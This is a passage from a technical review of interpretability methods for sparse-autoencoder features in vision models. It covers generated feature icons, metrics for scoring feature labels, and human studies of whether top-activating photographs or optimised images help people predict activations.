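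An unchanged icon has at least two possible explanations. The feature's direction may not correspond to anything visible, or the generator may not be able to produce what the feature represents. Ramesh and colleagues found that their generator was poor at rendering text, so a feature for printed words could be meaningful and still have a useless icon. The top-activating images can help tell these explanations apart. If they all contain printed words, the generator is the more likely cause.

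A generator's training data can create similar gaps. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed images marked as harmful or offensive from the data for their version of Kandinsky. Daujotas found features for nudity and for sickness and injury. If Kandinsky 2.2's training data was filtered in a similar way, icons for these features might look milder than the photographs that activate them, although neither source tests this.

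Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, generated pictures much like icons for all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. For each feature, they set its activation to 50 and generated a picture with UnCLIP, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. They scored each picture by its average similarity to the 16 images that activate the feature most. Two blank starting points gave nearly the same average scores, 0.654 for a white image and 0.642 for an SAE with all other features set to zero.

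They also scored how well a single concept from a fixed list matched each feature's activations. Only 11.88 percent of features were above average on both scores. This figure isn't comparable with Daujotas's 88 percent, because "above average" is a relative standard. About 26 percent were above average for the match to a concept and 55 percent for the picture, so if the two scores were unrelated, roughly 14 percent would have been above average on both. Features that matched a concept well were therefore no more likely than others to produce a picture resembling their top images. Kulkarni and colleagues also report that ordinary SAE features often produced noisy pictures.

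A feature can change a generated picture but have little control over CLIP's own output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely each neuron and SAE feature affected the model's output, and found that only 10 to 15 percent were steerable.

### What the generator may add

It is harder to notice when the generator adds something that the feature does not represent. A generator trained on ordinary pictures may bring back the misleading correlations that icons are supposed to avoid, as may the learned priors used to make some optimised images.

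If the template for the invented stripes-or-zebra feature is a plain mug, a striped mug as the icon would be strong evidence for "stripes", since a zebra feature would rarely produce one. Suppose instead that the icon is a zebra, which a "zebra" feature would produce with probability 0.95. If the generator adds only what the feature represents, a "stripes" feature might produce a zebra with probability 0.05, and the icon would favour "zebra" by 19 to 1. If the generator tends to turn stripes into zebras, that probability might be 0.4, and the icon would favour "zebra" by only about 2.4 to 1.

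Making several icons from different starting noise helps to identify accidental details, because these vary from picture to picture. It does not expose a consistent tendency of the generator, such as adding a zebra, which would affect every icon. This limits the reasoning of Ramesh and colleagues, since a property that stays the same across icons could come from either the embedding or the generator's training.

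A second generator would be a better check, although the results might be hard to reconcile. Kulkarni and colleagues compared UnCLIP with LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. Across 1,329 concepts that they had trained into the SAEs for both models, the correlation between how well a concept steered UnCLIP and how well it steered LLaVA was only 0.06. The two models used different versions of CLIP, which may partly explain the mismatch.

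Ramesh and colleagues also found a case in which the pictures generated from an embedding didn't match CLIP's classification of it. In a well-known test image, the word "iPod" covers part of an apple. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 percent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 percent, yet the generated pictures usually showed apples and never iPods. An icon can therefore show something that has almost no influence on CLIP's classification.

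Gu and colleagues say that one drawback of using diffusion models to interpret features is that removing noise step by step adds uncertainty. Meissen and colleagues use synthetic counterfactual pairs for labelling, and these also depend on what a generator can produce.

### Features of the generator itself

A separate generator is unnecessary when the network under study already makes pictures. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a picture in one to four steps. Its main network has 11 groups of layers, called transformer blocks, that take in information from the prompt. Each block updates the embeddings on a grid of positions in the picture. Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE, with 5,120 features, on the updates from each of the four blocks that affected the picture most.

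To make an icon, they give the model an empty prompt, remove one block's usual update and add a single feature at every position instead:

$$d_{out} = d_{in} + \gamma k \mu\, w$$

Here, $d_{in}$ is the embedding that enters the block, and $w$ is the feature's decoder direction. $\mu$ is the feature's average activation on the pictures where it is active, $k$ is the number of features normally active at each position, and $\gamma$ adjusts the strength. With $k = 10$ and the standard setting of $\gamma = 1$, the feature's activation is ten times its average.

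Surkov and colleagues multiply by $k$ to make up for the features they have switched off, but this probably overcompensates. If ten features each had an activation of $\mu$ and their directions were perpendicular, their sum would have a length of $\sqrt{10}\,\mu$, or about 3.2$\mu$, whereas the single feature in the icon has a length of 10$\mu$. These icons therefore also use an unusually strong push.

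Daujotas's fourth step adds the direction straight to the embedding, which avoids the SAE's reconstruction errors. Such errors were large enough to matter in Surkov and colleagues' work, where replacing the down.2.1 block's update with its reconstruction changed the colour of each pixel by an average of 65 on a scale from 0 to 765.

Icon quality depended heavily on the block. The last column below is CLIP's similarity score between the icons and the word "texture". For comparison, random generated images scored 0.13 and photographs of real textures 0.18.

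| Block | Likely role | Icons | Similarity to "texture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Recognisable objects and scenes | 0.16 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | Omitted, since most changes were very subtle | 0.14 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | Abstract and hard to relate to the top images | 0.18 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Texture-like patterns | 0.20 |

*Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's web page, recommends these pictures as previews of features, and the public demo for *One-Step is Enough* has a "Feature Icon" button that works best for down.2.1 and up.0.1. Despite the icon failures in up.0.0, the top images for its features were mostly easy to interpret. They showed features for collars, suit buttons and the lower jaws of animals, and many features had the expected effect when the researchers changed them within a full picture. Surkov and colleagues think these features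 often need relevant features from other blocks to have an effect, and an empty prompt does not supply them.

In down.2.1, the icons sometimes helped to refine an interpretation. For a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, one feature was active on the suit, but its top images and icon suggested costumed characters in a festive scene rather than just a suit. Another feature was active on strings of lights but seemed to represent party decorations in general.

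Surkov and colleagues also tested whether the icons in this block matched labels made without them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the labels from generated images that activated each feature to varying degrees. The average CLIP similarity between a label and its feature's icon was 0.19, which is closer to the 0.21 for strongly activating images than to the 0.12 for random ones.

This is better evidence that icons and top images usually agree than Daujotas's ratings are, because the labeller had not seen the icons. It is still weak evidence about ambiguous features, because an average can hide the cases where the icon contradicted the label, which is where an icon would be most useful.

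An icon made from the model's own output needs no outside generator, but it still needs a starting point. With the random noise Surkov and colleagues used, the empty prompt produced something like a nature painting, with a lot of green and brown. The layers they had not changed also contributed to the picture. Someone who saw only the icon could mistake leftover foliage for part of the feature, so it is important to show the unmodified picture next to it.

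In *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), the company Goodfire labelled 10,240 features from the same composition block using icons alone. It generated three icons for each feature from different starting noise and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a label. Goodfire warns that the icons and labels are often uninterpretable or misleading for features that represent positions, such as one active only in the four corners of images and another along the top border. A few top-activating images with heatmaps would probably have made these patterns obvious.

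Other features show their full effect only when the picture already contains something they can change. When Goodfire placed a "fighting" feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. An icon made from an empty prompt has no animals for the feature to change. Daujotas's template includes a subject, which is presumably why it could show a feature such as "being held", but no single template will suit every feature.

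A feature may also look different alone than when combined with others. Goodfire found no single feature for a cat's whole head, only narrower ones for cats' eyes, close-ups of their faces and the fur around them. A weighted mixture of features produced a cat's head, but the strongest feature in the mixture produced a different creature on its own.

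## How can one tell whether a label or a visual summary is right?

Researchers test a label by using it to predict a feature's activations on held-out images, which nobody used to write the label. They can test a visual summary the same way, by having a person or a model predict activations from the pictures instead of words. The result depends heavily on which images the test includes and which score the researchers calculate.

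### Precision, recall and the choice of negatives

Most scores compare two lists, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. One list contains the feature's activation $a_i$ on each image $i$. The other contains $c_i$, a number for how well the label fits that image, which can come from human raters, existing annotations or a model. In the simplest case both lists contain only yes-or-no values. True positives (TP) are images that fit the label and activate the feature. False positives (FP) fit the label but do not activate the feature, and false negatives (FN) activate the feature but do not fit the label. Three common scores use these counts:

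$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Precision is low when a label is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. F1 is high only when both are high. Some papers treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than the label as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the names of precision and recall.

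A detection test estimates these scores from a sample. A judge, usually a language model, receives the label and a mix of positives (images that activate the feature) and negatives (images that do not), and predicts from the label which images are positives.

In a made-up example, a feature responds to white tail feathers, but a labeller has called it "bird". The test has 100 positives and 100 negatives. All the positives show birds, so the judge gets them right and recall is 1. If 60 of the negatives also show birds, the judge gets those wrong, so precision is 100/160, or 0.625, and F1 is 0.77. If only 5 of the negatives show birds, precision is 0.95 and F1 is 0.98, although the label is no better.

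Random sampling could produce the second test. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 images, of which 5,000 show birds, and the feature activates on 100 images, all of them birds. Birds make up 4,900 of the 99,900 inactive images, so a random sample of 100 negatives would contain about five birds. On the whole dataset, the label's precision is only 100/5,000, or 0.02. The table shows how several scores change with the test images. The last two scores are explained later in this section.

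| Test images | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, 100 negatives (60 birds) | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 positives, 100 negatives (5 birds) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Whole dataset | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.975 | 0.14 |

Hard negatives, which resemble the positives, show that the label "bird" is too broad, whereas a set of 100 negatives with only five birds barely shows this. But hard negatives do not give an accurate estimate of precision across the dataset either.

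Random negatives are nevertheless common in tests of language-model features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the testing pipeline, used ten random negative sentences per feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". A label that mentioned only "Tom" could get a perfect score, because few random sentences contain the name without "Hello" before it. The same study also checked labels against exact word patterns. About half the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5 percent, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

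*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a more demanding test. Besides 50 random negatives, it uses up to 50 texts that activate another feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature itself. For the tail feature, the equivalent would be photographs that activate a neighbouring feature for beaks or wings but not the tail feature.

Detection has other weaknesses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in public test data can inflate label scores. Yes-or-no answers also ignore how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 artificial features whose correct labels were known. It compared each correct label with one that identified the same scenes as active but reversed which of them had the stronger activation. The paper's own scoring rule, DAME, ranked the correct label higher 42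 percentage points more often than binary detection did, with partial credit for ties.

### Ratings by people

People can judge whether a label fits an image without another model. In perhaps the most common test, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, raters see a feature's top-activating images and say whether the label describes them. If the score is the fraction of images that fit, this test measures only recall. The label "bird" would get a perfect score for the tail feature, since every top image shows a bird.

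To measure precision, raters must also judge images that do not activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that having three people rate every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for a single label.

Rater error is a particular problem for rare concepts. In a small study of five neurons with clear meanings, raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, if one rater checked each of the 100,000 images in the invented dataset, the raters would correctly mark 87 of the 100 images that show white tail feathers and wrongly mark about 13,000 others.

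The researchers reduced both problems. They used a cheap image-and-text model to estimate which images would be most informative, showed raters those images more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling to keep the estimate unbiased. This cut the number of ratings needed about thirtyfold. They also combined ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1 percent of images fit a label and raters are wrong 13 percent of the time, an image that two out of three raters mark as fitting has only about a 6 percent chance of fitting, yet a simple majority vote would accept it. Using Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings by about another factor of five, and the total cost of the planned study fell from $108,000 to $720.

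### Choosing between two images

In another test, an evaluator sees two held-out images and chooses the one that should activate the feature more. With $N$ pairs, the score is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the chosen image in pair } j \text{ has the higher activation}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. The evaluator can use a label, example images or any other visual summary, so the test can directly compare labels with visual summaries. A later section covers how well people do at this task.

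If each pair contains a random positive and a random negative, the expected accuracy equals the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_+ > c_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_+ = c_-)$$

Here $c_+$ and $c_-$ measure how well the label fits the positive and negative images. With random negatives, an evaluator who knows only the label "bird" chooses correctly about 97.5 percent of the time, because few negatives show birds. If both images always show birds, the evaluator must guess, and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

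Gu and colleagues therefore built their test from pairs of images that look alike. The two images' embeddings had to be more similar than those of 99 percent of random pairs. One image had to activate the feature above its 85th percentile, and the other at most 15 percent as strongly. The model GPT-5.6-Terra then chose between them. "Bird" is a poor answer in this test when both images show birds. But the test doesn't cover moderate activations, because it includes only pairs with a large difference in activation. A good score also doesn't show how often the label would be wrong across a whole dataset.

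### Simulated activations

A simulation test asks the evaluator to predict the strength of each activation. Researchers then compare the predictions with the true values using the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages, and $c_i$ is now the predicted activation. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, while 0 means there is no linear relationship. Errors of scale don't affect the score, so predictions that are always double the actual activations can still have a correlation of 1.

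Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this test from language models to vision SAEs. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and used the model LLaVA to describe every square. For each feature, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave the language model Gemma the descriptions of the squares in five of these images, along with the feature's activation on each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it write a label.

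Gemma then received this label and the descriptions for the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicted the activation on all 160 squares in these ten images, and the correlation between its predictions and the true activations was the feature's autointerpretability score. For example, a feature that Gemma labelled as responding to green vegetation scored 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the squares as a control, the average score in one set-up fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score does depend on what the squares contain.

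Mixing top and random images brings back the problem of easy negatives. In the "bird" example, the correlation is 0.95 with 100 positives and 100 random negatives but only 0.14 on the whole dataset. Predicting each square separately should help, because "bird" would also imply activation on squares that show only a head or a wing. But Gemma saw only LLaVA's written descriptions, so the test could not use the colour of the tail if LLaVA left it out.

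To check the score against human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people. They excluded five whose descriptions were missing or very vague, which left 16. The study used two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five top images per feature, with each square marked as low, medium or high activation, and wrote what the feature seemed to represent. They then predicted the activations on ten more images, five top and five random.

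Six of the 20 test images had zero activation everywhere, so no correlation could be computed for them. On the other 14, the correlation between the model's score and the participants' score was 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma predicted the activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

This is modest support for the measure. The interval is wide, and it was calculated as if the 14 images were independent, even though they come from only two features. Water was easier than branches for both Gemma and the participants, which could explain part of the correlation. Neither feature was chosen for being ambiguous, although some participants described the animal's surroundings in general instead of naming branches or water.

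### Established measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with six other measures on 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image networks and three datasets. The other measures were reconstruction quality, the share of features active at once, the distance of decoder directions from real embeddings, the greatest similarity between two decoder directions, the number of feature pairs that were ever active together, and Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are.

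The researchers treated a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction as high. Only three pairs of measures reached this level, and in two of them the relationship was the reverse of what the researchers expected. The monosemanticity score did not correlate highly with any other measure, including the simulation score. For example, ordinary embedding numbers from DINOv2's final layer had a slightly higher average monosemanticity score than SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), but a lower simulation score (0.28 against 0.35).

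Some disagreement is expected because most of these measures do not involve labels. The comparison also averaged over many features in each SAE, so it cannot show whether two measures would identify the same good labels within one SAE. It does show that good reconstruction and a sparse dictionary are not substitutes for testing the labels.

### Masks, similarity and generated images

Several automated scores for image features avoid asking a judge about each image. Ferrando and colleagues used a segmentation model, which marks the part of an image that matches a phrase. They compared the marked region $M_{label}$ with the region where the feature is active, $M_{feature}$, using intersection over union (IoU):

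$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{label} \cap M_{feature}|}{|M_{label} \cup M_{feature}|}$$

Suppose a bird covers 60 patches and its white tail covers 6 of them. If the feature is active only on the tail, the label "bird" has an IoU of 0.1. "Tail" and "white tail" both have an IoU of 1 because they cover the same patches, so IoU can't distinguish between them. IoU also relies on the assumption that the feature is active at the place that caused the activation, and attribution showed that this is sometimes false. Ferrando and colleagues averaged the score over top-activating images, so it doesn't account for images that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

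CLIP similarity compares the label's embedding with the embeddings of a feature's top images, after covering everything outside the active region:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{I \in T_k} \cos\big(\text{CLIP}_{text}(label),\, \text{CLIP}_{image}(I)\big)$$

The set $T_k$ contains the $k$ top images, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The score also uses no negative examples, so a label can score well by naming something that merely accompanies the feature in all the top images. CLIP may also be insensitive to small differences, such as the density of a pattern.

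Gu and colleagues found that the CLIP score and IoU changed little, and did not improve consistently, when the labeller received more pictures. GPT-5.6-Terra labelled 200 features of DINOv3 on a bird dataset from four combinations of pictures. It saw the top images alone, with low-activating images, with reconstructions that showed the feature increased and reduced, or with both. The CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and IoU stayed between 0.232 and 0.248.

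The same labels differed more in the two-image test. Accuracy was 62.9 percent for labels written from top images alone and 67.3 percent for labels written from both top and low-activating images. With 1,000 pairs, this gap is about twice the standard error if the pairs are treated as independent, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The CLIP scores differed by only 0.002, too little to choose between the labels, and the score fell from 0.204 to 0.202 while accuracy rose.

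The last kind of automated test works in the opposite direction. A generator makes new images from the label, and the researchers measure how strongly they activate the feature:

$$\text{synthetic activation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(G_j) \qquad \text{AUROC} = P\big(S(G) > S(I)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(S(G) = S(I)\big)$$

$G_j$ is the $j$th generated image, $I$ is a random photograph and $S$ is the feature's activation pooled over the image. Suppose 20 of 100 images generated from the label "bird" show a white tail and activate the feature, while the other 80 and nearly all random photographs have zero activation. The AUROC is then about 0.6, so the test detects that the label is too broad.

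*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a language model feature that a public label described as representing web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Generation tests are bad at detecting labels that are too narrow. A label such as "bald eagle with its white tail spread" could produce images that all activate the tail feature, even though the label leaves out every other white-tailed bird. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the generator may have failed to draw what the label describes.

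These differences can change which labelling method looks best. In Ferrando and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3, labels from masked top images and labels from the blank-image method had the same average IoU, but the first had an AUROC of 0.723 and the second 0.675.

### When one label fits several features

A label can predict a feature's activations well and still fail to distinguish that feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this a collision. McCann counted how often the same wording appeared across existing short labels, which experts had written for 722 SAE features in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

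The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1 percent) shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features in 18 places across the two models. The experts added notes to some of these, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", which suggests they knew the short label left something out. The paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the single duplicate it mentions does not explain the difference.

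McCann also measured how much a label helps to identify a feature. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits of information. The remaining uncertainty after reading the label is:

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_{\text{labels } l} \frac{n_l}{722}\log_2 n_l \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of features with label $l$. An uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

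Shared labels may be less common in a typical dictionary. Nearly all of the most frequent labels in this collection concern singular and plural words, so many of the features came from a narrow area. Two features in different layers or models can also represent nearly the same thing, and then a shared label is not a mistake. Shared labels are more worrying when the features respond differently, as Gu and colleagues' features for the presence and the density of a pattern do.

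McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of on-and-off activations must receive the same detection score. The result is limited, because no test based on those activations could tell such features apart. When their activations differ, a detection test can notice the collision if its negatives include cases where only the other feature is active. McCann's proposed discrimination score makes this comparison directly:

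$$S_{disc}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t_f) > J(t_g)\big)$$

The sum covers the $k$ features $g$ whose activations are most similar to those of feature $f$. The text $t_f$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and the text $t_g$ activates $g$ but not $f$. $J$ is the judge's estimate, based on $f$'s label, of whether a text activates $f$. If $f$ and $g$ both respond to birds but to different parts, the label "bird" will score about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

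With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection, according to McCann. McCann also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features with the same label. This takes little compute but is crude, because it penalises true duplicates and a labeller could avoid the penalty by changing a word. McCann proposes both scores but does not test them on new labels.

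### Checking the measures themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for scores that rate how well a label matches a neuron. Both tests start with a label that matches well. The missing-labels test removes half of the images counted as fitting the label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until twice as many are counted as fitting, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

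The researchers applied the tests to 18 scores, using neurons from vision and language models and idealised neurons that matched their labels perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. Only five passed: F1, IoU, correlation, AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) and cosine similarity between the lists of activations and label values. The IoU here compares sets of images across a dataset, so this result does not apply to a mask score that uses only top images.

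Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. AUROC fell for only 59 percent of real neurons, mainly because most features and concepts are rare. In the invented dataset, adding a few thousand wrong birds to 95,000 easy negatives hardly changes the AUROC but reduces precision to almost zero. Correlation passed on a random sample of images. It failed when half of the sample came from the highest activations, where it fell for only 60 percent of real neurons. The simulation score of Chiaburu and colleagues uses the same kind of sample, which is a reason for caution about it.

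A score that passes both tests can still be unreliable in other ways. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked whether the scores rated correct labels above wrong ones for neurons with known meanings. On a scale where random guessing is near 0 and perfect separation is 1, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67. Most of these neurons were in final layers, so the results may not hold for neurons in the middle of a network.

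A high label score also does not show that the network learned the feature or uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs could get similar label scores on a trained language model and on one with random parameters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had random feature directions or activation patterns. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the random versions scored 0.87. A random feature may respond consistently to something that has a name, so its label may still be accurate.

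### Testing features against annotated concepts

If people have already recorded what each image contains, researchers can test features without a labeller. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used CUB, a bird dataset annotated with 312 attributes such as the colour and pattern of body parts, and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each concept, they found the SAE feature whose on-and-off activations gave the highest F1. They also allowed small groups of features to match one concept, since an SAE may represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

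A high F1 can still result from properties that occur together. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one annotated property changed, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and removed failed edits by hand. For the scenes, they removed one kind of object. Their perturbation score is:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

$\Delta_{add}$ is the average change in whether the features for the added property are active, and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the same for the removed property. If adding spots turns on the spot feature in 70 of 100 pairs and turns off the solid-colour feature in 50 of them, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7 − (−0.5), or 1.2. A feature for a background that often accompanies spotted birds should not change, because the background stays the same.

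Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The perturbation score fell to nearly zero for both controls, and the F1 match was also clearly lower. The average monosemanticity score changed little, but its creators designed it for individual features rather than whole SAEs.

The F1 match and the perturbation score did not always rise together. For one SAE type on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the perturbation score peaked at a small dictionary size and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that can match an annotation by coincidence, so the researchers subtracted the F1 of an untrained SAE when they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

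Edited pairs are probably the most direct of these tests for an ambiguous feature, because they change one candidate property and keep the others fixed, but they depend on the quality of the edits and annotations. If no annotator recorded how dense a pattern was, a feature that responds to density might match an attribute for the pattern's presence, and no edited pair would distinguish the two.

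## Do visual summaries help people predict what a feature responds to?

People who have seen a feature's top-activating images can usually tell which of two new photographs activates it more. Photographs help them at least as much as optimised images do, and often more. But most of the evidence comes from pairs chosen to be easy, and accuracy falls sharply when the pairs get harder. A person can also choose the right photograph without knowing which of several shared properties the feature responds to, so people who predict well may still label the feature incorrectly.

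### Photographs against optimised images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of features in Inception V1. Each feature was a channel, and its activation was averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine reference images that activated the feature strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the feature's activation range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly.

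In the first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks judged 45 features. They were correct 92 ± 2 percent of the time with photographs as reference images and 82 ± 4 percent with optimised images made using Olah and colleagues' method. (The ranges are two standard errors.) With no reference images, they were close to chance (50 percent). Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster, and more often very confident, with photographs than with optimised images.

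The test may seem to favour photographs unfairly, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. They also found that optimised images activated the features roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs, which agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues saw in ResNet-50. Stopping the optimisation early removed this difference, but the resulting pictures hardly resembled anything meaningful.

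A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without relevant expertise, and used 80 features. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), although a study this small could miss a modest difference. Participants also did better when they had more reference images:

| Reference images | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
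| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

The experiment in the bottom row used the same conditions as the first experiment. The result for photographs barely changed, but the result for optimised images was 10 points lower, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

Participants did only slightly better on features that researchers had chosen as interpretable than on random ones. Easy features tended to represent clear object parts or shapes. Hard ones had varied reference images, did not match a familiar concept, or involved small details such as eyes. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

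### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimised images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Borowski and colleagues' task tested this claim only weakly, because two unrelated photographs differ in many ways and a participant needs to notice only one useful difference. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a stricter test with two copies of the same photograph.

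A square patch 90 pixels wide covered a different place in each copy. The researchers had tried every position and kept the two that left the feature's activation highest and lowest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the feature more.

This task is harder because both copies show the same scene, so recognising the general kind of picture does not help. If the reference images show birds on branches, the participant has to decide whether covering the bird or covering the branch would reduce the activation more. The task is also closer to a causal question, since the participant must predict what happens when only one part of an image changes.

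The researchers collected answers from 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60 ± 3 percent with no reference images and 68 ± 4 percent with optimised images. It was 66 to 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Workers did significantly better with each of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the four kinds showed no clear difference from each other. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

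Participants without reference images beat chance because some parts of a photograph usually matter more than others. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered was correct 63 percent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area. These rules use no information about the feature, yet the best visual summaries improved on them by only about five percentage points.

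The results do not support the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes, at least for this method and network. They also suggest that the advantage of photographs is limited, since top-activating photographs probably help people recognise the kind of picture that activates a feature but are less useful for finding which part of the picture is responsible.

This test is coarse because the patches are large. If the photographs were 224 pixels square, as in the earlier experiment, each patch covered about 16 percent of the picture. A patch that size would easily hide both the throat and the eyes of a small bird, so the task could not distinguish between those two readings. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some errors may reflect pairs with nearly equal activations.

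### Nine networks and harder pairs

Both studies used Inception V1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since more of their features could have a neuron of their own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks. These had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

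More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 features, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as reference images, the workers were about 80 percent accurate for all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and two newer designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

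Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for all seven networks where the researchers tested both. They left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for making them. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still better.

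More training data seemed to affect which layers were easiest to interpret. In the two networks trained on 400 million images with CLIP's method, people's predictions were more accurate for features in later layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.64 for the vision transformer and 0.39 for the ResNet. For the same designs trained on ImageNet alone, the correlations were weaker and not significant.

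In the standard task, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a feature's range of activations. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs and the same reference images. The most important result for labelling is that accuracy fell sharply, even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile and so activated the feature more than 99 percent of the dataset did. With optimised images, accuracy on the harder pairs was close to chance.

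Features whose responses were easy to predict for strongly activating photographs were not always easy to predict for milder ones. A label based on top-activating images may therefore describe a feature's strongest responses well but its weaker ones poorly. The researchers checked whether the milder photographs belonged to a separate cluster of responses, which would have made the harder test unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly.

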